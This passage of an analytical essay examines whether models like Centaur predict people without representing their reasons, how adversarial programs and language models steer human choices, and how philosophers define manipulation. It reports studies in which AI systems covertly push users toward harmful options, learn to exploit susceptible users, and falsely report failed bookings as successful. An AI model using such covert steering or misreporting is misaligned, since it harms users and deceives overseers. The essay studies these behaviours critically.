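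The order to answer J is also hard to interpret, because no participant ever received it. Centaur had to predict the next choice of someone whose record showed them pressing other keys. A human reader of that transcript would also conclude that this person was ignoring the order. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* that Centaur predicts how a story about a participant continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself.

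Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a larger test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 and divided the transcripts into instructions, stimuli (what the participant saw), feedback after each choice, and past choices. Then they removed information in stages. In the most important stage, they kept the layout of every line but replaced its content with vague phrases, so that a triangle became "a shape" and a score became "some points". If the models relied on the layout and the past choices, this should have done little harm to their predictions.

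They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (guessing score − score with information removed) / (guessing score − score with full transcript)

A share of 1 means the models lost nothing, and 0 means they did no better than guessing. The shares in the table are averages over eight models and 27 experiments. The last column shows what each share would mean in a hypothetical experiment with two options, where a model with the full transcript typically gives the person's actual choice a probability of 61%.

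| What the models could read | Share kept | Probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 | 61% |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 59% |
| Content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 | 49% |
| Past choices only | −0.26 | 47% |

In the last two rows, the models also had a minimal statement of which answers were possible. Masking the content accounts for 75.7% of the total fall from 1.00 to −0.26, which Oh and Gobet describe as destroying 75.7% of the learned information. Removing the instructions accounts for 12.5% of the fall and removing the layout for 11.7%. Masking did more damage than their description suggests, because the models had 84% of their advantage over guessing before it and did slightly worse than guessing after it.

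Oh and Gobet therefore confirm that these models can do without most of the instructions, but not that they can do without the rest of the task. They also found that past choices were enough in the two experiments where Xie and Zhu had reported this, but those two were not typical of the 27 experiments.

The numbers are negative because the models, which were trained on complete transcripts and tested on damaged ones, did worse than guessing. Past choices themselves can't be worse than no information, because a forecaster could ignore them and guess. In two experiments the models predicted better when Oh and Gobet removed the trials than when the trials contained vague phrases, perhaps because the models treated "some points" as a real score. The results show what these models rely on, but not how well a different model could predict if it were trained only on past choices, as a model built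 by a company with only click records would be.

### Using a number and representing a reason

A model can use the content of a stimulus without representing anyone's reasons. Suppose a participant can press N for an 80% chance of 4 points or U for a certain 3 points. If the 4 becomes 40, a good model will give a higher probability that she presses N. It might do so because it represents her as wanting points, or only because it has learned that people tend to press the key next to the bigger number.

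For the participant, the 40 is a reason to press N only because she wants points. If she wanted to lose them, the same number would be a reason to press U. A model that represents her reasons must connect the number to her aim, so that changing the aim reverses the number's effect. Masking the number cannot show whether a model makes this connection, because its predictions would get worse either way.

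A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether it accounts for people's reasons. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) discusses a game with two slot machines in which the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. If someone plays the first machine for 50 rounds and the second for the next 50, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. Its only mistake is at the switch, when the player responds to a new reason. In most experiments people's reasons change rarely, so a model can miss nearly all such changes and still have an excellent score.

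Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play the game, with its own choices added to the transcript in place of a person's. In some runs it never switched machines after the reversal. Unmodified Llama predicted people's choices less accurately, but its switching was more like a learner's. Centaur also took a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, in which players must work out an unstated rule that changes without warning. It made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by losing track of the right one.

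Binz and colleagues had reported better results from letting Centaur play a game that measures how much people explore. It averaged about 54 points per choice and people averaged about 53, with similar amounts of exploration. Namazova and colleagues found that people explore more in this game when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Both findings can be true, because two players can earn the same total even if only one of them considers how long the game will last. Someone with a reason to explore would consider that, so the second comparison is more informative about whether Centaur leaves reasons out.

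### A test for reasons

A better test would change people's reasons while leaving nearly everything else the same. Suppose participants have played the slot machines for 50 rounds, and the experimenter then announces that from now on every point will be deducted from their pay. The machines, keys and payouts stay the same. Most people who understand the announcement will immediately switch to the machine that gives fewer points. A model that represents their goal should predict this switch in round 51, before it has seen anyone make it. A model that has only learned which numbers go with which keys will predict that people keep choosing as before, and will adjust after a few choices that contradict its predictions.

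Two further announcements would rule out simpler explanations. One would give the same news in very different words, which should not change the forecast. The other would say that the points will be deducted from the pay of a machine in another room, which gives the participants no reason to switch. A model that reversed its forecast whenever the words "points" and "deducted" appeared would wrongly reverse it here. The experimenter would also have to give every announcement to real people, a comparison that was missing for the order to answer J.

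A version of this test could work for the woman with the streaming subscription. If the service dropped the series she follows, a model that represents her reasons would predict a higher chance of her cancelling as soon as it received that information. The click model's prediction would not change until customers like her started leaving.

Some critics would say that even a model that passed would show nothing about how people think. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against an "ascription fallacy", which is to infer that a machine works the same way as a person because it produces the same output. They report that other language models, not trained on a well-known two-stage decision task but able to look up information about it, predicted people about as well as Centaur does. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly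 argue that Centaur is a model of behaviour, not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could fit almost any data with some regularity, including data that no human mind would produce.

These are good objections to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less to whether it leaves reasons out. A model can represent what someone wants without wanting anything itself or thinking as that person does. The proposed test is only whether the model's forecasts depend on the person's goals in the right way.

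### When an account of reasons catches up

One of Binz and colleagues' own experiments shows how an account in terms of reasons that predicts worse than a model like Centaur can catch up. Participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had approved each one. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in words, and asked for an explanation. One explanation it produced was that people pick the product with more approvals and use the best expert to break ties.

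This rule predicted people better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure that penalises unnecessary complexity, where lower is better. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a better expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which scored 71.7.

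Participants could recognise as reasons both that more experts liked one option and that the best expert liked the other. Centaur's large lead before the revision came from a crude account of how people weigh their reasons, a possibility Rajcic and Søgaard raise. Until then, a supporter of the first view could have cited the lead as evidence that people are better predicted without their reasons. One experiment cannot show that every such gap would close.

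Oh and Gobet describe a similar comparison outside the laboratory, in which Kuperwajs and colleagues trained neural networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the game 4-in-a-row. Using the networks, they found systematic failures in a model in which players look ahead using rules of thumb. A goal model can therefore be wrong about people in regular ways even when everyone knows the goal. As with the product ratings, researchers can use the failures to improve the goal model.

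### How much anyone could predict

Comparisons like these use the network to estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given that people's responses are partly random. A theory that scores well below the ceiling is missing some systematic pattern in those responses.

On average over 34 experiments from Psych-101, Oh and Gobet's best model got 48% of the way from guessing to perfect prediction, while the specialised theories got 30%. The eight models in the main comparison scored nearly the same, although the largest was more than twenty times the size of the smallest. This would make sense if they were all close to a ceiling.

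But a trained model's score gives only a lower bound on how predictable people are. Oh and Gobet accept that their training method, rather than the data, may be limiting the models. A transcript also leaves out most of a participant's life. If she starts pressing keys at random because she wants to finish before lunch, her choices will be noise to any model given only the transcript, even though she has a good reason for them.

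The models no longer performed alike on experiments they had not trained on. Across 18 new experiments, the gap between the best and the worst of the eight was almost nine times as wide as on the familiar ones, and the larger models were clearly better. All 14 of the models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best untrained one on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. In a new arithmetic task with two possible answers, most of them did no better than chance, and even the original Centaur typically gave the person's answer a probability of only 58%. Dennett's example of the mathematician in the box is relevant here, because the easiest way to predict someone's answer to seven times five is to do the multiplication.

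Predicting a particular person is even harder. Psych-101 doesn't track individuals across experiments, so Centaur could not learn how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, recruited 601 people and assigned each six of twelve tasks. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's record in another. To test whether the record mattered, they also gave the model another person's record.

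With the right person's record, the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) of the actual responses was higher by the following amounts:

- about 7% in tasks about risk and delay, for instance from 42% to 45%;
- about 6% in tasks about sharing and cooperation;
- about 2% in slot-machine games;
- less than 1% in tasks about categories, estimates and similarity.

These improvements are real but small. When the researchers left a task out of the new training altogether, the new model beat their retrained version of Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks and lost on three, mostly by tiny margins. The new model also underestimated how much people differed in how well they played one of the slot-machine games.

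Participants in Asano and colleagues' study spent about half an hour on artificial tasks. A company with years of records of one customer doing the same few things could predict those things much better. The study provides no evidence that the company could also predict how she would act in an unfamiliar situation.

The model seems to have learned something about what people prefer. Asano and colleagues could partly infer from its internal states how willing each participant was to take risks in a card game, even when the model had only a record of that person playing slot machines. The pattern became clearer once the model was given the description of the card game. It apparently came to represent this trait although it was trained only to predict choices, on data that didn't label participants as cautious or bold. A willingness to take risks is not a reason for any particular choice, but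 it is part of what makes an 80% chance of 4 points attractive to one person and not to another.

### What stronger models might do

The models in these studies are small and weak by the standards of late 2026. The original Centaur uses a language model from 2024, and the largest model Oh and Gobet trained has 14 billion parameters. Within the range they tested, larger models predicted people better in new experiments, with no sign of levelling off. The poor results on unfamiliar tasks are therefore weak evidence about what a far stronger system could predict.

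But a model that is better at solving problems isn't necessarily better at predicting people. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, who found that the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant makes its choices less like people's. Asano and colleagues found that asking an ordinary language model to reason before it predicted made its forecasts worse. In slot-machine games, the typical probability it gave to each token of a person's response fell from about 40% to 19%. Perhaps it worked out what a sensible player would do and was too confident that people would do it. Stich's lemonade seller exposed the same weakness in the intentional stance. Training may fix this, since Oh and Gobet also describe a model that other researchers rewarded for accurate forecasts of risky choices, and whose written reasoning contributed to its accuracy.

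None of these studies can settle whether a much stronger predictor would leave reasons out, because none tests a person's reasons separately from the stimuli that usually go with them. The answer may depend on what the system has to predict. A company predicting what ten million customers will do on one cancellation page has seen nearly every situation before, so its model can succeed by learning which clicks follow which. An assistant predicting how someone will take news that nobody has received before can't rely on such a record. It would need some way to work out how the news affects what she wants. The argument about interpreters in *Agents and Devices* implies that an assistant that did this would be representing her goals, even if its makers had never mentioned them. Its success would then no longer be an example of predicting people without their reasons.

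## How a predictive model is used to steer choices

To steer a customer, a company needs to forecast how she would respond to each action it could take. Suppose the click model gives the woman a 70% chance of leaving without cancelling if the button is on the first page, and an 85% chance if it is on the second. The company can choose the second page without knowing why the forecasts differ. Comparing two layouts is easy, but if the company makes a hundred small decisions, each of which affects how she responds to the next, it needs a second program to search for a sequence that makes her less likely to cancel.

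### Practising on an imitation

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built and tested such a pair of programs. The first, which they call the learner model, imitates people. It is a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next. It takes in a person's last action, the reward for it and what is now on the screen, and gives a probability for each possible next action. The researchers trained it on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. Its input doesn't describe what those people wanted or what their instructions were, so it is a mechanistic model. It is also far smaller than Centaur.

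The second program, the adversary, chooses what the person will see or earn. It learns by trial and error, scoring points whenever its opponent does what the researchers want. It needs far more practice than volunteers could provide, so it is trained against the learner model. The researchers try it on new people only after this training.

They did this for three tasks. The *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* gives the size of each network as its number of cells, the units that store its summary of the past.

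| Task | Cells | People imitated | People steered | What the adversary decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 10 | 484 | 157 | Which squares would pay in each round |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 8 | 770 | 139 | When the rare "hold back" signals appeared |
| Investing with a partner | 3 | 232 | 209 and 155 | How much of each investment to return |

### Rewards that nobody sees

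In the first task, a person repeatedly chooses the left or the right square and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary sets whether each square will pay, trying to make the person prefer one square, the target. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it can't simply assign more to the target. The 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from someone with no preference.

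The adversary succeeded by timing the rewards. A person sees only the result for the square they chose, so they don't notice a reward on the other square. The adversary put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a player chooses the target in 70 of 100 rounds. The adversary puts the target's 25 rewards in rounds where she has an 80% chance of choosing it, so she collects about 20. It puts the other square's 25 rewards in rounds where she has only a 15% chance of choosing that square, so she collects about four. She is rewarded in about 29% of the rounds where she chooses the target and about 13% of the rounds where she chooses the other square, although each square had a reward in exactly 25 rounds.

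The researchers found other tactics when they ran the adversary against the learner model. After a run of rewards at the start, an occasional reward was enough to keep the model choosing the target, so the adversary could save the rest for later. If the model chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In one simulation, the model tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary used up the other square's rewards at those moments.

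The steering may have cost people little money. The woman in the example earns 24 cents, and she would have earned 25 by choosing the same square every time, whichever it was. She also had good reason to prefer the target, because it had paid better whenever she tried it. The learner model doesn't represent her wish for money, but the tactic would fail on someone who didn't care about smiley faces. If she had learned how the adversary placed the rewards, she would have had a reason to disregard what she had seen.

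### Lapses and trust

The second task required less reasoning. People had to press the space bar whenever a common signal appeared, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare signal made up 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, without information about how each person was doing. It spread the rare signals across the task but put more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. Putting all of them there would probably have failed, because people would have had to stay alert for only a short time. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

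Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but unlike the smiley faces, the order of the signals influenced people without their taking it as a reason to press the wrong key. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found another influence of this sort in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They took a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck and made two nearly identical copies, altering one to push image-recognition networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People could look for as long as they liked, and when asked which copy was more like a cat, they agreed with the networks about six percentage points more often than chance. The networks had been trained to recognise pictures, not to predict people, and the effect appeared when viewers had almost nothing else to base their choice on.

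In the third task, a person invests with a partner, played by the adversary, over ten rounds. Each round, the person gets 20 units and may hand over any amount, which the experimenter triples. The partner then returns none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled sum.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries for this game. One was trained to earn as much as possible for itself. It returned a lot at first to win people's trust, then sharply cut its repayments, and gave back nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it might return 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments.

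The other adversary's goal was to make the two players' total earnings equal. If someone invests 10 units, the partner receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20. If someone invests only four, they keep 16 and the partner receives 12, so their earnings will differ even if the partner returns nothing. This adversary therefore also had to build trust, but it then repaid people in proportion to what they invested. The gap between the players' earnings was significantly smaller than with either the selfish adversary or random repayments.

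Both adversaries were trained on the same three-cell model of human investors. A model of how people respond to repayments can serve either purpose, so its accuracy is not evidence of which one its owner intends.

### Where the imitation fails

The learner model was trained only on data from people under ordinary conditions. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that the adversary, which is designed to create unusual conditions, may push the model into situations its training data didn't cover, where its forecasts will be poor. Searching for the best sequence probably makes this worse. Among thousands of candidates, some will look good only because the model overestimates their effect, and the search will tend to pick those.

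In the game with two squares, the adversary got the learner model to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with 70% for people. The researchers suggest that the volunteers the model imitated may have differed from those the adversary steered. Overestimated effects could also explain the gap.

They used small networks to limit the problem. For researchers who want to produce a particular pattern of behaviour, they also suggest trying the method on people, retraining the model on how they respond, and repeating the process. They conjecture that this will often work but did not test it. A company that can change its website at will could easily try this, because each change produces new records of how customers behave.

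### What the model of people adds

Comparison with the 50% baseline shows how far people were steered, but much of that steering might have been possible without a good model of them, because any adversary that controls the rewards has an advantage. The best evidence on this comes from another simulation, which used an adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. Against the learner model trained on data from people, this adversary achieved 58%, compared with 76% for the adversary trained against that model. Knowing how people in particular respond therefore made a large difference, at least against a model of them.

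A model of behaviour can also be used to choose the explanations people are shown for a recommendation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked people to make judgements, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI system. The system recommended an answer and explained it by showing how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had supposedly counted for or against it. Li and Yin trained a small neural network to predict people's answers from the facts, the recommendation and the explanation. The network predicted answers correctly between 65% and 79% of the time, depending on the task.

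They then replaced the numbers in the explanation. A program started with random values and adjusted them step by step to raise the network's predicted probability of a chosen answer, while keeping the total in support of the AI system's recommendation. In some cases, the new explanation therefore had to support a recommendation that it was meant to make people reject.

In one version, the program was designed to make people favour some groups over others, for example by judging that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. People's errors became significantly more unequal between groups on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. In another version, the program was designed to steer people towards the answer most likely to be correct, and they became more accurate in three of the four tasks. In both versions, people rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent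 as ordinary ones, although the numbers no longer described how the AI system had reached its recommendation.

Li and Yin compared their explanations with those from two standard methods, neither of which is designed to influence people. The study's results don't show how much the behaviour model added, because a dishonest designer without one might also have influenced people effectively by choosing misleading numbers by hand.

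### A hidden aim may be enough

Language models can steer people with much less preparation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with the language model GPT-4o. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Among the fitness trackers, for instance, one harmful option was cheap at first but came with a subscription that eventually took it over budget. One version of the assistant tried to help. Another secretly aimed to persuade the person to choose a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and urgency.

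Adding the tactics to the hidden aim made little difference to people's choices. With either manipulative version, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of purchase decisions, compared with 36% (in the abstract) or 28% (in the results section) with the helpful version. In decisions about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend, the figure was about 42% with either manipulative version and 13% with the helpful one. The tactics may have made the assistant's motive easier to detect. In the purchase decisions, 29% of people whose assistant had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim.

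Both manipulative versions had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, desires and emotions, and both had the results of a personality test. Like a con artist, they took the intentional stance towards the people they manipulated, so the experiment did not test mechanistic prediction.

In a larger test of a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). The model argued for one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements without revealing that this was its aim. In one condition the researchers told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in another they told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

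In the policy conversations, 30% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, and 9% when it was not. Yet in most comparisons the two conditions changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally often. The exceptions were investments, where the cues helped strengthen people's existing views, and supplements, where they helped reverse people's preferences. People changed less, on average, in conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt. That doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, since the model may have used them when it was already failing to persuade.

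Results also varied by topic and country. The AI had the most effect on decisions about investments and the least on decisions about supplements, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's views less than the cards did. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in the other two countries, so a company that measured its influence in one market would know little about its influence in another.

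### More claims or a better model of the listener

Predicting individuals does not seem to be the main source of an AI system's persuasive power, because giving it information about each person helps only a little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Personal information, such as a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, increased the AI's effect by only 0.43 points on average.

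Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts based on other theories of persuasion did less well, and some did worse than the basic instruction. But the methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a method much like the learner model and the adversary. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two openly available models. The smaller model's effect rose from about six points to nine, matching an unmodified version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average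 gain was only 0.6 points.

The open models also made more factual claims when the forecasts selected their replies, so a one-line instruction to give evidence might have achieved the same result more simply. The forecasting model, like Centaur, might represent listeners' reasons, so the gain of 2.3 points isn't clearly due to mechanistic prediction.

A later experiment supports this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved people 4.1 points further. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and messages of about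 50 words, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over these coached debaters disappeared.

The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters because it could say more, and there was no sign that it understood its listeners better. Presenting people with so many claims appeals to their capacity to respond to reasons, but leaves them little chance to check any of the claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

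These experiments suggest that a mechanistic model helps more when its user controls the timing, order or payoffs of many small choices than when its user has to persuade someone by argument. In the game with two squares, the adversary couldn't communicate with anyone and could only use a tactic fitted to human habits. A cancellation page is closer to that game than to a debate, because its designer controls the order of the choices.

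### Learning whom to target

The small average benefit of personal information could come from a large effect on a few people. If it moved 2% of listeners by an extra 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the 2025 study found. A company might care a great deal about that 2%, though there is no evidence that the study's result arose this way.

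In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a language model can learn to single out such people without anyone intending it. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to earn approval from users simulated by language models. In each round, they recorded which replies received a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down and retrained the model on the results.

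In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but the rest approved of encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. Through training on feedback, a single network learned both to recognise susceptible people and to exploit them, without a separate model of users to consult.

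This kind of targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Removing harmful conversations from the training data sometimes replaced one harmful behavior with another. A booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. After filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. When a model from the therapy setting was made to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which is also how people defend paternalism.

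No real users took part, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward harmful advice or how easily a model could recognise them. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority of such users is enough to create the danger. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human approval can lead models to mislead real evaluators about whether an answer is correct.

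### From laboratory choices to real decisions

Participants in most of these experiments had little to lose. A smiley face was worth a cent, and the fitness trackers were fictional. Akbulut and colleagues let people give up part of a small bonus for a cause, an investment or a supplement. Talking to the AI made people significantly more willing to do so than reading the cards did, but only in the investment study.

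AI systems can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

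The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was only 0.05. In the second experiment, telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, adding 16 points. A strategy that could mix all the techniques added 24. Studies that measure only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what people can be led to do.

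The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition. The AI got many of them to do something they favoured but hadn't done. The woman may be in the same position if she has been meaning to cancel since the spring. An assistant working for her might get her to cancel in a few minutes, while one working for the company might have much more difficulty making her want to stay.

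In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared an AI system with professional fundraisers. Each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

These effects fade. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. But the charity keeps the money already donated, and the company needs to influence the woman only on the evening she opens the cancellation page. If she leaves without cancelling, the next payment goes through on Friday, even if she later changes her mind about the service.

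Paid participants also have a reason to keep talking to a chatbot they might otherwise ignore. Shopping may be a more natural setting, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes the effects of AI persuasion on genuine purchases from large catalogues as largely unexplored. None of these experiments used a mechanistic model to steer a decision as serious as taking out a loan or choosing a medical treatment. A company could run a modest experiment of this kind on its own cancellation page, where customers face real charges, and would not have to publish the result.

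## When steering by a predictive model is manipulation

In the game with two squares, the adversary steered players without threatening or lying to them. Whether this was manipulation depends on the definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with rational persuasion. But they disagree in practice about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

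Four cases bring out where the main accounts differ:

- Timed rewards: a program places the rewards in the game so that players come to prefer one square, although both squares carry the same number.
- Fair split: a program that learned in the same way, from a model of human investors, chooses its repayments so that it and its human partner earn the same.
- Picked argument: the streaming company has hundreds of messages on file, and its click model picks the one most likely to stop the woman from cancelling. The message is that she still pays the price from when she joined, and that rejoining later would cost her four dollars a month more. This is true, and it matters to her because she may want the service back in the winter. The model picks it only because customers with records like hers tend to stay after seeing it.
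- Late argument: a manager at the company has thought about the price difference and considers it a good reason to stay. He sends her the same message at half past eleven at night, because he knows that she is tired by then and will raise fewer objections.

### What the main accounts imply

People often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this description covers little except hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which don't stop anyone from thinking. If we instead count every influence that isn't rational, dressing up for a job interview becomes manipulation.

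Sunstein holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to someone's capacity for reflection and deliberation. How much engagement is sufficient depends partly on values, but some cases are clear. The picked argument gives the woman something to think about and leaves her to think about it. The late argument reaches her at an hour when she will think less, so it is manipulative to some degree. The timed rewards and the fair split are harder to judge. Players reflect on the payments they have seen, but nothing prompts them to ask who decided their timing.

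In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) pictures a manipulator as adjusting someone's three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator himself considers its ideal setting.

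In a story Noggle uses as an example, B. F. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway. If this conditioning gave Skinner a desire that none of his beliefs about where to stand supported, the students manipulated him. But a psychologist who uses the same technique to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about what she has reason to do is practising therapy.

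On this account, the timed rewards are manipulation if the designers know that the squares carry equal rewards and want players to believe otherwise. The fair split isn't manipulation as long as the program deserves the trust it builds. An investor who hands over all 20 units ends up with 30, and so does the program. The picked argument isn't manipulation either, because nobody is trying to lead the woman astray. The manager who sends the late argument is manipulating her if he hopes she will overlook something relevant. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has observed that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

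Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer believes, so under this definition a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this, and adds that such a person may be doing something worse. Under the same definition, a company could make all its customers afraid of missing out without manipulating them, if it honestly thought the fear appropriate.

Tactics such as nagging need not involve trickery, so some philosophers describe manipulation as a kind of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discuss a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the doctor. The doctor has neither convinced the patient nor made refusal impossible. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. Pressure has little bearing on the four cases, except that the woman might give in to the late argument just to get some sleep.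 Joel Rudinow's definition covers both deception and playing on a supposed weakness, so it would also cover a manager who relies on her tiredness.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. AI researchers often use versions of this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them. The timed rewards and the fair split are hidden influence, since players couldn't easily discover how the program was choosing. The late argument is too, if the woman doesn't realise why it came so late.

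The case of the picked argument is less clear, because she knows that the company wants to keep her but not how it chose the message. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note that people may not know how a system decides, how it learned, or even that it is operating. They find it unclear which kind of ignorance matters.

The main objection to this account is that guilt trips and nagging are manipulative even though they happen in the open. Carroll and colleagues argue that an influence people know about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. That seems wrong in the case of a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parents can refuse and suffer nothing worse than more nagging.

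The philosopher Michael Klenk asks instead why the influencer chose the method. He argues that people manipulate when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons for it. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he now calls it indifference, because "carelessness" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care. *Interpersonal Manipulation* uses this idea to argue, against Noggle, that manipulators need not want anyone to fall short of an ideal, since that may be only a side effect of choosing whatever works.

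On this account, the timed rewards, the fair split and the picked argument are all manipulation, because each was chosen only for its result. The manager cares whether his argument is good, but he didn't choose the hour to help the woman see whether it is, so his timing is manipulative even if his argument isn't.

| Account | Timed rewards | Fair split | Picked argument | Late argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
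| Failing to engage reflection (Sunstein) | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | To some degree |
| Leading astray (Noggle) | Yes | No | No | Yes, if he hopes she will overlook something |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | No | No | Only if she gives in to end the conversation |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes | Yes | Only if a hidden method of selection counts | Yes, if she doesn't see why it came late |
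| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The timing, but not the argument |

Classifying an influence as manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong. On a common view, manipulation is presumed wrong, but other considerations can defeat or outweigh that presumption. Someone could therefore say the fair split involved manipulation and still approve of it, especially if both players would have chosen an equal division anyway.

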